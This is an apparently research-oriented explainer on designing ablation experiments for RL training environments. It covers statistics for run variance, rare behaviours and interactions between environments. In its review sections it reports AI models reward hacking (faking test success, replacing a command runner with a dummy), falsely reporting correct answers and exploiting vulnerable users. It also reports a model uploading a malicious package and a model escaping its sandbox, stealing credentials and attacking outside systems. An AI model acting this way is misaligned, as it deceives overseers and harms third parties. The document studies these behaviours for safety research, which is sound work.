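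Even a seed that controls every random choice may not make runs much more alike. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its own seed on different hardware, with the same initial weights and data order. After safety training, the new models' prompt-by-prompt results had a correlation of 0.844 with each other and with those of the original. The correlation was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a single pretraining run. Tiny differences in how the processors calculate had apparently grown during training. Reinforcement learning is usually much shorter than pretraining, so such differences have less time to grow.

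Sahu and Pandey estimated the sources of variation in their agents. The training seed accounted for 10% or less, so matching seeds could have removed little of the variation. The sample of training data accounted for 48% on the hardest task, and much of the rest remained when the data and seed were the same. This suggests that giving both arms the same schedule of shared tasks, as in the protocol for the sales environment, is more useful than matching seeds.

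Analyzing runs in pairs can also widen the interval when there are few of them. With three runs per arm, the multiplier for the 95% interval is 4.30 for a paired analysis and 2.78 for an unpaired one, so pairing gives a narrower interval only if ρ is above about 0.58. Matching the runs takes almost no extra effort, but the developer should plan for the number of runs needed without matching and choose the analysis in advance.

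### Rare behavior

Suppose that in 1 of 10,000 cases, the model deletes a customer's records to hide a mistake. A test with 2,200 cases would have an 80% chance of finding no examples. To detect a doubling to 2 in 10,000 with 80% power, the developer would need about 235,000 cases per arm, even if results did not vary between training runs.

If a test finds no examples in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied it to their base model, which never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 cases. The true rate was therefore probably below 0.3%. To show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs 30,000 cases with no examples.

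The judge's errors matter more when the behavior is this rare. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would flag about 100 of them in 10,000 cases, along with the one real example. People or a second, more careful judge would have to check every flagged response. The developer can also write scenarios with a strong incentive to delete, so that deletion happens often enough to compare the arms. Those scenarios show whether the environment affects the behavior under pressure, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

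More test cases don't help when a behavior is rare because only a few training runs produce it. Sahu and Pandey trained ten models on their hardest task and found signs that the results fell into two groups, with about a 30% chance of ending up in the bad one. The evidence was suggestive (p = 0.07), but an environment could plausibly affect honesty in the same way. If it taught a bad habit in one run out of ten, there would be a 39% chance that none of nine runs showed it, and a developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The share of runs that go wrong would then be more informative than the average rate of the behavior across runs.

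### Forty environments and twenty traits

Testing all 40 environments for 20 traits requires 800 comparisons. At the 5% level, about 40 will be significant even if no environment affects any trait. These false positives may come in clusters, since all 20 traits are measured on the same models and one odd run can distort the results for several traits.

This problem remains even when some effects are real. Suppose 40 of the 800 comparisons have a true effect and the experiment has 80% power to detect each one. It would detect about 32 of them and produce about 38 false positives among the other 760, so more than half of the about 70 significant results would be wrong.

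The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Requiring a p-value below 0.05/800, or about 0.00006, keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. It also triples the number of runs the developer needs to detect a 2-point effect, from about 9 per arm to about 27.

If the developer can tolerate a few false leads, it is more efficient to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this in three steps:

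1. Sort the 800 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. For a false discovery rate of 10%, find the last one in the list that is no larger than its rank × 0.10/800.
3. Report that result and all those before it.

If this produces 30 findings, the 30th-smallest p-value can be at most 0.00375, and about three of the 30 are likely to be false. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation. Comparisons that share a baseline can be correlated in more complicated ways, so the developer should treat the 10% as approximate.

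Estimates that pass such a filter tend to be too large. With one run per arm and s = 1.5, only a measured effect of more than 4.2 points is significant. If the true effect is 2 points, every significant estimate is at least twice the true size, and the average one is about 5.3 points. With nine runs per arm, the average significant estimate is about 2.2 points. Small experiments can also show an effect in the wrong direction. Sahu and Pandey calculated that a typical published improvement, measured with a single run under noise like theirs, would have the wrong sign about a third of the time. The cleanest correction is to rerun the flagged comparisons with new seeds and estimate the effects from only the new runs.

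Partial pooling corrects the estimates without new runs. It treats the 40 environments' effects on honesty as a family and pulls each estimate toward the family average, more strongly when the measurements are noisy:

adjusted effect = average + τ²/(τ² + SE²) × (measured effect − average)

Here SE is the standard error of one measured effect, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across environments. With nine runs per arm, SE² is 0.5. If the 40 measured effects have a variance of 0.75, noise accounts for 0.5 of it, so τ² = 0.25. If the average effect is zero, a measured effect of 2 points then shrinks to 0.25/0.75 × 2, or about 0.7 points. With one run per arm, SE² would be 4.5, and the same measurement would shrink to about 0.1 points.

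This works well when the environments are broadly similar and nobody has a reason to single one out. It can hide a real outlier, because the calculation assumes that the true effects roughly follow a bell curve. The developer suspected the sales environment from the start, so its effect on honesty should remain the main comparison, tested at the ordinary 5% level, while the other 799 comparisons are used to look for unexpected effects.

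### Null results as bounds

Suppose nine runs per arm give a difference of 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +1.7. The difference is not significant, but the environment may still affect honesty. An increase of 1 point is plausible, although an increase of 2 points is unlikely. With one run per arm, the same estimate would have an interval from −3.9 to +4.5, which would rule out very little.

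If the developer cares only about harm, a one-sided bound is more useful. The 95% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, here 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.71, or about 1.5 points. The developer had decided to act on an increase of one point, and this experiment can't rule out an increase that large. If the true effect is zero, about 28 runs per arm would give an 80% chance of an upper bound below one point.

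The developer can use an equivalence test to show that the environment changes honesty by less than one point in either direction. The environment passes if the whole 90% interval lies between −1 and +1. The developer has to set these limits before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to choose limits that the interval fits.

A single run can fall outside a bound on the average across runs. If none of nine runs with the sales environment develops a flagrant habit of lying, the habit could still appear in up to 28% of such runs, at 95% confidence. A developer who will train the final model only once should report that figure next to the bound on the average.

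## What published comparisons have found

The closest published case to the invented sales environment is Claude Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic later dropped this training because it had contributed to dishonesty, which apparently reduced commercial skill somewhat. In the vending-machine simulation at "Max" effort, the final balance fell from $10,937 for Opus 4.7 to $2,992 for Opus 4.8, though other changes between the releases probably account for some of the drop.

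The two kinds of training presumably taught different skills, negotiating and resisting scams. Anthropic dropped both together, so it's possible that only one caused the dishonesty and the other was worth keeping.

Anthropic reports the finding in one sentence of the system card, without saying how much more dishonest the training made the model, on which tests, or in how many runs. A developer with a similar environment can't tell whether to expect dishonesty to rise by half a percentage point or by twenty. Anthropic says it is working on business training that keeps the model ethical. Comparing the old training with the new would be a repair contrast, and other developers would learn more from it than from the removal.

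### The alignment environments left out of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic published more detail about a later model in September 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. It kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

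Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on a few early "alignment environments", among other things. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes an ordinary task impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The second version left these environments out, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

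Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 less aligned. Each version had only one training run, so a difference within the usual variation could not rule out a considerable effect. The tests were also a problem because Anthropic was not yet tracking biased reasoning closely.

Even with better tests, comparing the two versions would not have isolated the effect of the environments, because training for the second version also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that learns not to ask may become more willing to resolve its doubts by deciding to continue, which is close to what Mythos 5 did.

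Anthropic later ran a cleaner comparison. It took a checkpoint from midway through the reinforcement learning of Mythos 5 and trained a new branch from it with more alignment environments. A grader model then scored biased reasoning in 12 test scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10:

| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint, midway through training | 5.2 | 6 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |
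| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

The new branch improved on the shared checkpoint by 2.4 points, but the released model, which serves as the control, also improved by 1.1 points through ordinary training. The additional alignment environments therefore account for about 1.3 points.

For that estimate, Anthropic describes only one model per branch, and the "12 seeds" in its chart are test scenarios, not repeated training runs. Anthropic also built its scenarios for biased reasoning around situations that had produced such reasoning in Mythos 5 and other released models, which may make Mythos 5 look worse than the new branch. The size of the effect also depends on which tasks the added environments displaced, and Anthropic doesn't describe those tasks.

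The training records would not have settled the question. Anthropic searched them for episodes in which a model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or application was simulated. Late in training, such episodes made up about 0.14% of certain computer-use tasks for Mythos 5 and 0.21% for Claude Opus 5. Yet Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 on the test of biased reasoning, far better than Mythos 5. The rates are hard to compare because the two models trained on different mixtures, but someone who read only the records would have expected Opus 5 to do worse on the test.

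### Rewarding beneficial traits

OpenAI's study of beneficial traits has a better control, a baseline model trained with the same amount of compute. Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction under pressure. In one, a model has to admit uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion. The model trained on these conversations beat the baseline on 44 of 53 benchmarks not used in training.

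The benchmarks aren't independent, because many of them measure similar things and all of them test the same trained models. One unusually honest model could win on dozens at once. Treating each benchmark as an independent coin toss therefore overstates the evidence. On that assumption, the probability of 44 or more wins would be less than one in a million if the two kinds of training were equally good. The count also doesn't measure the size of the gains.

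Two further experiments tested how far the effect spreads. In one, the researchers rewarded the traits only in conversations about health, and the model improved on non-health tests of reward hacking, deception and general misalignment. In the other, they left out all health and science conversations, and the model still did better on health questions graded against criteria written by physicians. The model would not have improved in either case if it had only memorized answers or learned habits specific to the subjects it trained on.

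Both experiments changed the subject of the conversations but kept their general form. The benchmarks of harmful agentic behavior are a harder test because the model acts instead of giving advice. In the main experiment, the trained model improved on these benchmarks too.

The researchers also tested the models with prompts that asked for a harmful persona, such as one that gives misleading medical guidance. These prompts lowered the baseline's scores substantially but had a smaller effect on the model trained for beneficial traits. Prompts that asked for more helpful health answers improved both models by similar amounts, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions. An ablation that measured only default behavior would miss the difference in how the models respond to harmful prompts. In the sales example, the models from runs A and B might be equally honest by default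 but differ when a user asks them to mislead.

### Does reward hacking lead to broader misbehavior?

Removing a hackable environment is easy to justify if cheating there makes the model worse everywhere, but researchers disagree about how often that happens.

The dispute began with *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic. The researchers used coding environments from Anthropic's real training, and told the model about possible hacks either in the prompt or by first training it on synthetic documents about them, written to resemble ordinary web text. Models that learned to hack went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Their misbehavior included sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Preventing the hacking prevented this, as did "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training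 that hacking is acceptable, so that a hack no longer counts as disobedience.

Outsiders have no access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's environments, so Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models. They took programming problems from a public collection and left three loopholes in the grader, one of which lets a program exit with a success code before the tests can fail. Their control used the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. This repair contrast separates the effect of hacking from the effect of programming practice.

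One study tested two sizes of Olmo 3 and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In one set-up, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack anyway in most runs. In another, the models first trained on roughly 70,000 documents about the hacks, and the prompt didn't mention the hacks. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, with two seeds each, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

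The effects on other behavior were uneven. After training on the documents, the larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its control. The smaller model had the highest misalignment scores, but its control had also drifted toward misalignment, so the effect of the hacking is less clear. Most of the increase came from the scenario in which the model can frame a colleague. The worst model's overall score, averaged over six tests, was 12.8%. Its 65% rate in the colleague scenario contributed 10.8 of those points.

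A third experiment found almost no effect beyond the hacking itself. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese open model, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. The researchers gave no hints about the hacks, and the models found many by trial and error. For example, GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success.

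Both models also cheated more in new environments, though unevenly. In one maze task, the model rarely looked for the file containing the scoring rule, but when it did, it found the file and exploited the rule. Before and after training, both models scored about zero on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except that Kimi sometimes failed the scenario about disrupting a monitor.

This null result comes from comparing models before and after training, without a control trained with the loopholes closed. The missing control matters less here than it would for a positive finding, because a control mainly guards against blaming hacking for changes that something else caused. A more serious worry is that the models may have had too little training. The researchers had trouble finding good settings for Kimi, and they discarded the end of the GPT-OSS run because the model had begun to write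 random tokens in a small share of its attempts.

| Study | How the model learned about the hacks | Hackable tasks | Broader misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Documents or prompt | Anthropic's own coding environments | Consistent across tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Documents, prompt or both | Programming problems with three loopholes | Uneven, mostly on two tests |
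| *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* | Trial and error | Many coding environments, many kinds of hack | Almost none |

### What might explain the disagreement

The documents could be a cause, because they might teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character, so that a model that learns to hack also takes on the character's other traits. In related preliminary experiments at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that merely discuss Claude's tendency to hack could raise or lower the amount of hacking.

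The Olmo experiments offer a partial test, because the researchers used documents and prompts both separately and together. (They combined the two by accident, through a configuration error.) These are the reported rates of framing the colleague:

| What the model received | Olmo 7B | Olmo 32B |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that describes the hacks and forbids them | 18%, 18% | 27% |
| Documents | 65%, 39% | 25%, 15% |
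| Documents and the prompt | 44%, 71% | 16% |

The documents seem to matter a great deal for the smaller model and not at all for the larger one. The comparison is rough because the runs with only a prompt started from a different version of Olmo. They are also the most misaligned runs of their kind, so the typical rate with a prompt alone may be lower. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the documents raised the overall misalignment score before reinforcement learning began, and so before any hacking, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their model. Some of the misalignment that seems to result from hacking could therefore come from training on documents about it. Comparing with the control with closed loopholes removes that part only if the control model was trained on the same documents.

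How the prompt describes the hack could matter as well. A model that hacks after being told not to is disobeying as well as cheating, and the disobedience may be what generalizes to other behavior. There is little evidence for this in open models. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six instructions, ranging from forbidding the hacks to asking for them. Framing the colleague and disrupting the monitor were most common after training with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic's result would suggest. There was only one run per instruction, so this may be chance. In the experiment with Kimi and GPT-OSS, the researchers tried to produce misalignment by adding, partway through training, stern warnings that hacking was "profoundly unsafe". Hacking fell and then rose again, and behavior on the other tests didn't change.

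The training itself also differed in two ways. Three loopholes that work on every problem might teach a model one simple lesson about what kind of agent it is, whereas dozens of task-specific hacks might teach it a collection of tricks. This explanation came after the results, and it fits poorly with the Anthropic study, whose environments were probably diverse too. The other difference is a penalty that some training programs apply when a model moves away from its starting behavior. In the Olmo experiments, a higher penalty was associated with more cases in which the model reasoned honestly about the problem but then gave an answer containing a hack. The researchers suspect that hacking without reasoning about it is closer to memorization and generalizes less.

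The choice of starting model explains the most about the studies' different results with the fewest assumptions. GPT-OSS 120B is the only model in both open studies, and both found little or no harm from its hacking. When it had both the documents and the prompt, it learned to hack and its misalignment score fell significantly. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other about this model. They disagree mainly about whether Olmo or GPT-OSS is the better guide to other models. Supervised fine-tuning on insecure code can still make GPT-OSS broadly misaligned. But OpenAI had already fully trained it as an assistant, and earlier safety training may limit the effect of later environments.

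To separate these explanations, a team would need to start from one model and independently vary the documents, the prompt, and whether the loopholes are open. That makes eight kinds of run, before repeating any of them. No published experiment has used this full design, though the Olmo study comes close.

### Misbehavior where there is a score to win

A later Anthropic experiment suggests that researchers may have been looking for the harm with the wrong tests. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable, to approximate a real training run by a company that had made no serious effort to prevent hacking.

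In simulated security tests, the model, which the researchers call Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked an outside system that it had already described as real, although the instructions put everything outside the exercise off limits. Its visible reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. However, it appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or where misbehaving would not have earned a high score. The researchers found no signs of self-preservation, sabotaging research or seeking reward beyond the current task.

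The starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorized attack. But the trained model differs from it in everything learned in the 80 environments, including ordinary skill at long tasks, so comparing the two can't show that hacking was the cause. The right control would be a model trained on the same environments with the loopholes closed. Released models are a partial substitute, because they have also had a lot of reinforcement learning. In its September assessment, Anthropic tested eight of them on a simplified copy of one attack, and none carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 trained to hack, apparently the same model that was trained in the 80 environments, did so in 38% of test runs, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 52%. This makes hacking a likely cause. However, the interval reflects repeated tests of a single model, and a mixture made up of hackable environments gives a model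 far more exposure to hacking than one flawed environment among 40.

These results fit the experiment with Kimi and GPT-OSS quite well. There, too, changes appeared in tasks where the model could work out what would earn points, but not in the tests of character. The Olmo results are harder to reconcile with this pattern, since it isn't obvious how framing a colleague would earn a model points. The early Anthropic study also found misbehavior in a wider range of situations, so it remains unclear how far hacking spreads.

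An ablation that relies on a standard honesty test may miss the environment's effect. The researchers behind Hacker-Opus say it is very hard to tell from normal behavioral tests that the model is misaligned. The sales developer should therefore include held-out tasks in which lying would visibly raise the score and an honest solution is difficult or impossible. If the sales environment taught the model to put closing a deal above the truth, the effect is more likely to appear in those tasks than in the note about the cost table.

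### Changing one feature of an environment

Removing an environment shows whether it matters, but a developer who wants to repair it also needs to know which part is responsible. To study this, IBM researchers built environments that each had a single planted flaw. In one of their four "vulnerability games," described in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, a model answered questions and then reported whether its answers were correct. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to report that their answers were correct whether or not they were. In another game, harmful requests came in two writing styles, and the models learned to respond safely to one style and unsafely to the other.

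Simple arithmetic shows why the frequency of audits could matter so much. Suppose that a false claim of success earns one point if nobody checks it and costs one point if an audit catches it, while admitting an error earns nothing. If auditors check a share q of the answers, the average payoff of lying is

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

Lying earns more reward than honesty whenever auditors check fewer than half of the answers. A developer could then turn an environment that discourages lying into one that rewards it by lowering the audit rate from 55% to 45%, without changing the tasks. The hint experiment described earlier had a similar threshold.

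The team also found that learning one exploit generally helped models succeed at others or discover them faster, and that a "student" model trained on a cheating model's outputs cheated more. IBM Research reports the direction of these effects but not their size. The effects concern cheating in other hackable games, which is more similar to the original cheating than dishonesty in ordinary conversation is.

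In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) ran a more controlled experiment, changing features of one environment step by step. They trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three environments with three seeds, for a total of 99 runs. This was feasible because each run was small, with 300 updates and ten attempts per update.

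In each environment, half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded advice that pleased them even if it was bad for them. One such user is an aspiring model who wants to hear that smoking is a good way to stay thin. The other users preferred sound advice. A separate judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly each response exploited the user, and the main measure was a difference:

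exploitation gap = average score with gameable users − average score with other users

A large gap means that the model has learned to pick out vulnerable people and treat them worse. Surprisingly, the relationship between model size and the gap differed between environments. In Therapy Talk, larger models had smaller gaps (rank correlation −0.84). Larger models had larger gaps in Action Advice, where users also ask about harmful behavior (+0.81), and in the third environment, which is about political opinions (+0.72).

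To find out why two such similar environments had opposite results, the researchers made Action Advice more like Therapy Talk in three steps, keeping each change when they made the next:

1. They presented the chatbot as a therapist instead of a general assistant.
2. They added a description of the user's character to the prompt, which said openly if the user was vulnerable.
3. They replaced the users' messages so that gameable users no longer had a distinctive, approval-seeking style.

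The first change was enough to stop exploitation from increasing with model size. The second had an unreliable effect. The pattern came close to that of Therapy Talk only after the third. The researchers conclude that larger models respond better to open signs that caution is needed, and are better at detecting and exploiting subtle signs that a user wants approval.

A developer needs this kind of evidence for a repair, but the design leaves some doubt about which feature caused which effect. The changes were cumulative, so the effect of removing only the approval-seeking style is unknown. The first step also changed both the model's instructions and those of the grader that predicted users' satisfaction. A correlation across models shows which ones exploit users more, but not how much they do it. It could change because large models improved or because small ones got worse, and a developer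 would care which.

Eshuijs and colleagues took the largest gap that each run reached, which favors erratic runs. They also recorded exploitation during training, in the same environment, so the experiment does not show whether a model that flattered would-be smokers also became less honest about its own work. A developer could use the same method and add a held-out test. For example, one version of the sales environment might state that a buyer is inexperienced, and another might leave the model to infer it from the buyer's messages.

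The same experiment also showed that tests on untrained models can be poor substitutes for training runs. Three of the Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, began with a gap of zero. After training, the 4-billion model exploited gameable users more than the two smallest Qwen models did, while the 7- and 14-billion models exploited them much less. The researchers then sampled 100 responses from each of the 11 untrained models in each environment, and the initial gaps didn't show this reversal. Most standard safety benchmarks predicted the outcome no better. A sycophancy benchmark predicted it in Action Advice, where safer scores went with smaller gaps (a correlation of −0.87), but not in Therapy Talk.

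## How environments in a mixture change one another's effects

The effect of the sales environment on honesty depends on the other 39 environments. Suppose one of them is a fundraising environment, in which the model writes to donors and the grader counts the money they pledge. Both environments reward exaggeration. If either is enough to teach the habit, removing the sales environment would change little, because the model would still learn to exaggerate from fundraising.

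An interaction is the amount by which the joint effect of two environments differs from the sum of their separate effects. To calculate it, the developer needs the trait rate T for four mixtures. The other 38 environments are the same in all four, and a filler takes the place of whatever is missing:

interaction = T(both) − T(sales only) − T(fundraising only) + T(neither)

If the interaction is zero, the sales environment has the same effect whether or not the mixture includes fundraising.

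### Two worked cases

Suppose adding sales to the other 38 environments raises the rate of false notes by 6 percentage points, adding fundraising instead also raises it by 6, and adding both raises it by 7. The interaction is then 7 − 6 − 6 = −5 points.

Two environments could together raise the rate of false notes even if neither does so alone. Suppose that in one, the grader rewards confident progress reports, and the model can finish every task, so its reports are true. In the other, many tasks are impossible, but the model never has to report on them. A model trained on both might confidently report that it has finished impossible tasks. If that raises the rate by 5 points, the interaction is +5.

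| | Sales and fundraising | Reports and impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of both together | +7 | +5 |
| Interaction | −5 | +5 |
| Add-one effect of each | +6 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | +1 | +5 |

Dropping both the sales and fundraising environments would lower the rate by 7 points, but dropping either one alone would change it by only 1 point. Detecting a 1-point change takes about 35 runs per arm if the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, so removing one environment at a time would probably show no effect from either.

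The leave-one-out method counts the harm from combining reports and impossible tasks twice. The two environments' leave-one-out effects add up to 10 points, although the pair adds only 5 points. A developer who dropped both environments would lose two sources of useful training, when dropping either one would have removed the harm.

For any pair, the leave-one-out effect equals the add-one effect plus the interaction, so a developer who measures only one of these effects can't tell whether the two environments interact. Removing an environment also makes earlier measurements of the others out of date. For example, removing sales raises the leave-one-out effect of fundraising from 1 point to 6, and removing the report environment lowers that of the impossible tasks from 5 points to zero.

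### Dividing the blame

A developer may still want one number per environment, for example to decide which suppliers should pay for repairs. The Shapley value provides one. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a group among its members. Imagine adding the environments to the mixture one at a time and noting how much the trait rate changes when sales joins. The change depends on which environments are already there, so the Shapley value is an average over every possible order of joining:

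Shapley value of e = average over all orders of [T(environments before e, plus e) − T(environments before e)]

These orders are only a way of counting and are unrelated to the order of training. Sales adds 6 points if it joins before fundraising and 1 point if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 3.5. Fundraising also gets 3.5, and the two shares add up to the actual 7 points. The reports and the impossible tasks get 2.5 points each.

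This is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total effect, interchangeable environments get equal shares, an environment that never changes the score gets zero, and when two trait scores are added together, each environment's shares for them add too. Anyone who accepts these conditions must therefore divide the 7 points this way.

An environment's Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of removing that environment. Sales has a Shapley value of 3.5 points, but removing it lowers the rate by only 1 point. If sales and fundraising each added 3.5 points without interacting, their Shapley values would also be 3.5 points, but removing sales would lower the rate by 3.5 points.

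The shares also depend on how the developer divides the tasks into environments. Suppose that sales and fundraising overlap completely, so that the rate rises by 6 points with either or both. Each gets a 3-point share of the rise. If the developer splits fundraising into letters and phone calls, and either alone is enough to teach the habit, each of the three environments gets 2 points, even though the training hasn't changed.

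An exact calculation for 40 environments would require the trait rate for each of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible subsets. Averaging over a random sample of orders in which the environments could be added gives an estimate, but each step in each order may still require a training run on another subset.

### Redundancy and cancellation

Sales and fundraising are redundant, meaning that each teaches much of what the other would have taught anyway. One reason to expect redundancy in reinforcement learning is that a model learns only from differences between its attempts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple equation for this, in which R is the reward, σ is the standard deviation of scores within a group of attempts, and k is a constant that depends on the training recipe:

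dR/dt = kσ

If training on fundraising has already made the model so persuasive that every sales attempt succeeds, rewards in the sales environment don't vary (σ is zero) and the model learns nothing more there.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Engels and Nanda failed to remove Gemini's confusion about the date by deleting prompts, possibly because the remaining data taught the same habit. Such redundancy doesn't explain why using another teacher model's answers removed the confusion, because the remaining data were still there. The new answers may have taught something that counteracted the habit. If so, repairing an environment could do more good than removing it, and a repair could be worth trying even if the leave-one-out effect is near zero.

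Engels and Nanda consider seven explanations for why filtering data works poorly. One is that the remaining examples contain versions of the trait too mild for a filter to catch. They also found that a tendency to express negative emotion depended less on the teacher model than the confusion about the date did.

Environments can also cancel each other out. If a sales environment adds 4 points to the rate of false notes and an honesty environment subtracts 4, their effects sum to zero without interacting, and removing either one reveals its effect. Removal is misleading when the honesty environment lowers the rate only if the sales environment is present. Suppose the rate is close to zero with neither environment, rises by 4 points with sales alone, and stays close to zero with honesty alone or with both. Removing sales from the full mixture then changes nothing, so the sales environment looks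 harmless. If another team later drops the honesty environment but keeps sales, the rate rises by 4 points.

Safety training sometimes corrects another environment's effect only in certain settings. In the Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts led to good behavior in chat, but misalignment persisted in agentic tasks. An average across settings can hide this difference. If 90% of the honesty test is chat, where safety training completely cancels the effect of sales, and 10% is tool use, where sales still adds 4 points, the measured effect is only 0.4 points. The developer should report chat and tool-use results separately.

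### Clean data that brings out a bad habit

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding harmless data can strengthen the effect of harmful data rather than weaken it. They told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on only these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After fine-tuning on both sets, the model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

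Longer training doesn't explain this. When the researchers trained a model on Michael's lists alone for the same number of steps, it produced no German. Training on twenty times as many of Michael's lists, without any others, led to German in at most 4% of answers. When they kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the proportions, the rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% Michael's lists and was zero with 100%. Neither dataset has an effect by itself, as in the invented pair of reports and impossible tasks, and the interaction is 72 points.

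The researchers also tried it with reward hacking. Their harmful examples showed an assistant gaming the criterion used to judge its work, under a system prompt that said its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. The researchers then asked unrelated questions. Under the grading-script prompt, a model trained only on the harmful examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, about the same as an untrained model. When harmful examples made up 20% of the data, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt but hardly changed under the ordinary one.

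Clarke and colleagues offer a regression model as a possible explanation, and a stripped-down version of it has only two weights. Let u be the weight on the task of continuing a list of numbers, and v the weight on the name Michael. The task is the more prominent feature, so give it a value of 3 and the name a value of 1. Every one of Michael's lists has both features and comes with the trait, so the weights have to satisfy

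3u + v = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy 3u + v = 1, where u is the weight on the number task and v is the weight on Michael's name. Regularization selects the pair with the smallest u² + v², which is u = 0.3 and v = 0.1. If Michael later asks for a short story, the number task is absent and the predicted strength of the trait is only 0.1. The clean lists have the task without the trait, which adds the requirement 3u = 0. Then u is 0 and v is 1, so the model predicts the trait at full strength whenever Michael's name appears, even without the number task.

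The effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the harmful data in task and format. Neither unrelated instruction data nor lists with the name removed produced it. Clean data isn't always necessary, however. Another small model, Gemma 3, learned to answer in German from 100,000 of Michael's lists alone, reaching a rate of 74% in one run.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning of small models, so they don't show that reinforcement learning environments behave the same way. But the sales environment contains a possible trigger, a system prompt that tells the model it represents a seller. Adding honest customer-service conversations to the mixture could teach the model to mislead people only when given that prompt. A developer can check for this by running the honesty test with and without the seller's prompt.

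### The order of training

When training has several stages, an environment in an early stage can change what the model learns from a later one. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using small neural networks that navigate mazes from images. An agent earned a reward for reaching an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 on two objects in sequence. They then put each agent in new mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

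Agents that learned to value a feature in the first stage still valued it after the second, even if the second goal didn't have it. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and the second goal's new feature less. In such cases, swapping the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small set of hidden values that training adjusts. In a simplified version, an agent's attraction to an object is the sum of the agent's values for the object's color and shape, and each stage raises both values equally until they add up to 1. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. A red ring then starts with an attraction of 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 each to red and ring.

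| Order of training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the ring were black, the two goals would share no features, and all four features would end at 0.5 in either order. In the example with the red ring, skipping the red cross stage would raise the final value of the ring feature from 0.25 to 0.5, although that stage contained no rings. A leave-one-out effect would include this change.

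Language models are very different from maze agents, and a developer who trains on all 40 environments at once has less reason to worry about their order. A team that trains in stages should put the filler in the same stage as the environment it replaces, and should repeat the comparison if the team later rearranges the stages.

### Earlier training

An environment's effect also depends on how common a habit was before reinforcement learning. In the idealized sales example, ten updates raise the share of misleading responses by about 2 percentage points if the share starts at 1%, but by about 17 percentage points if earlier training had already raised it to 10%.

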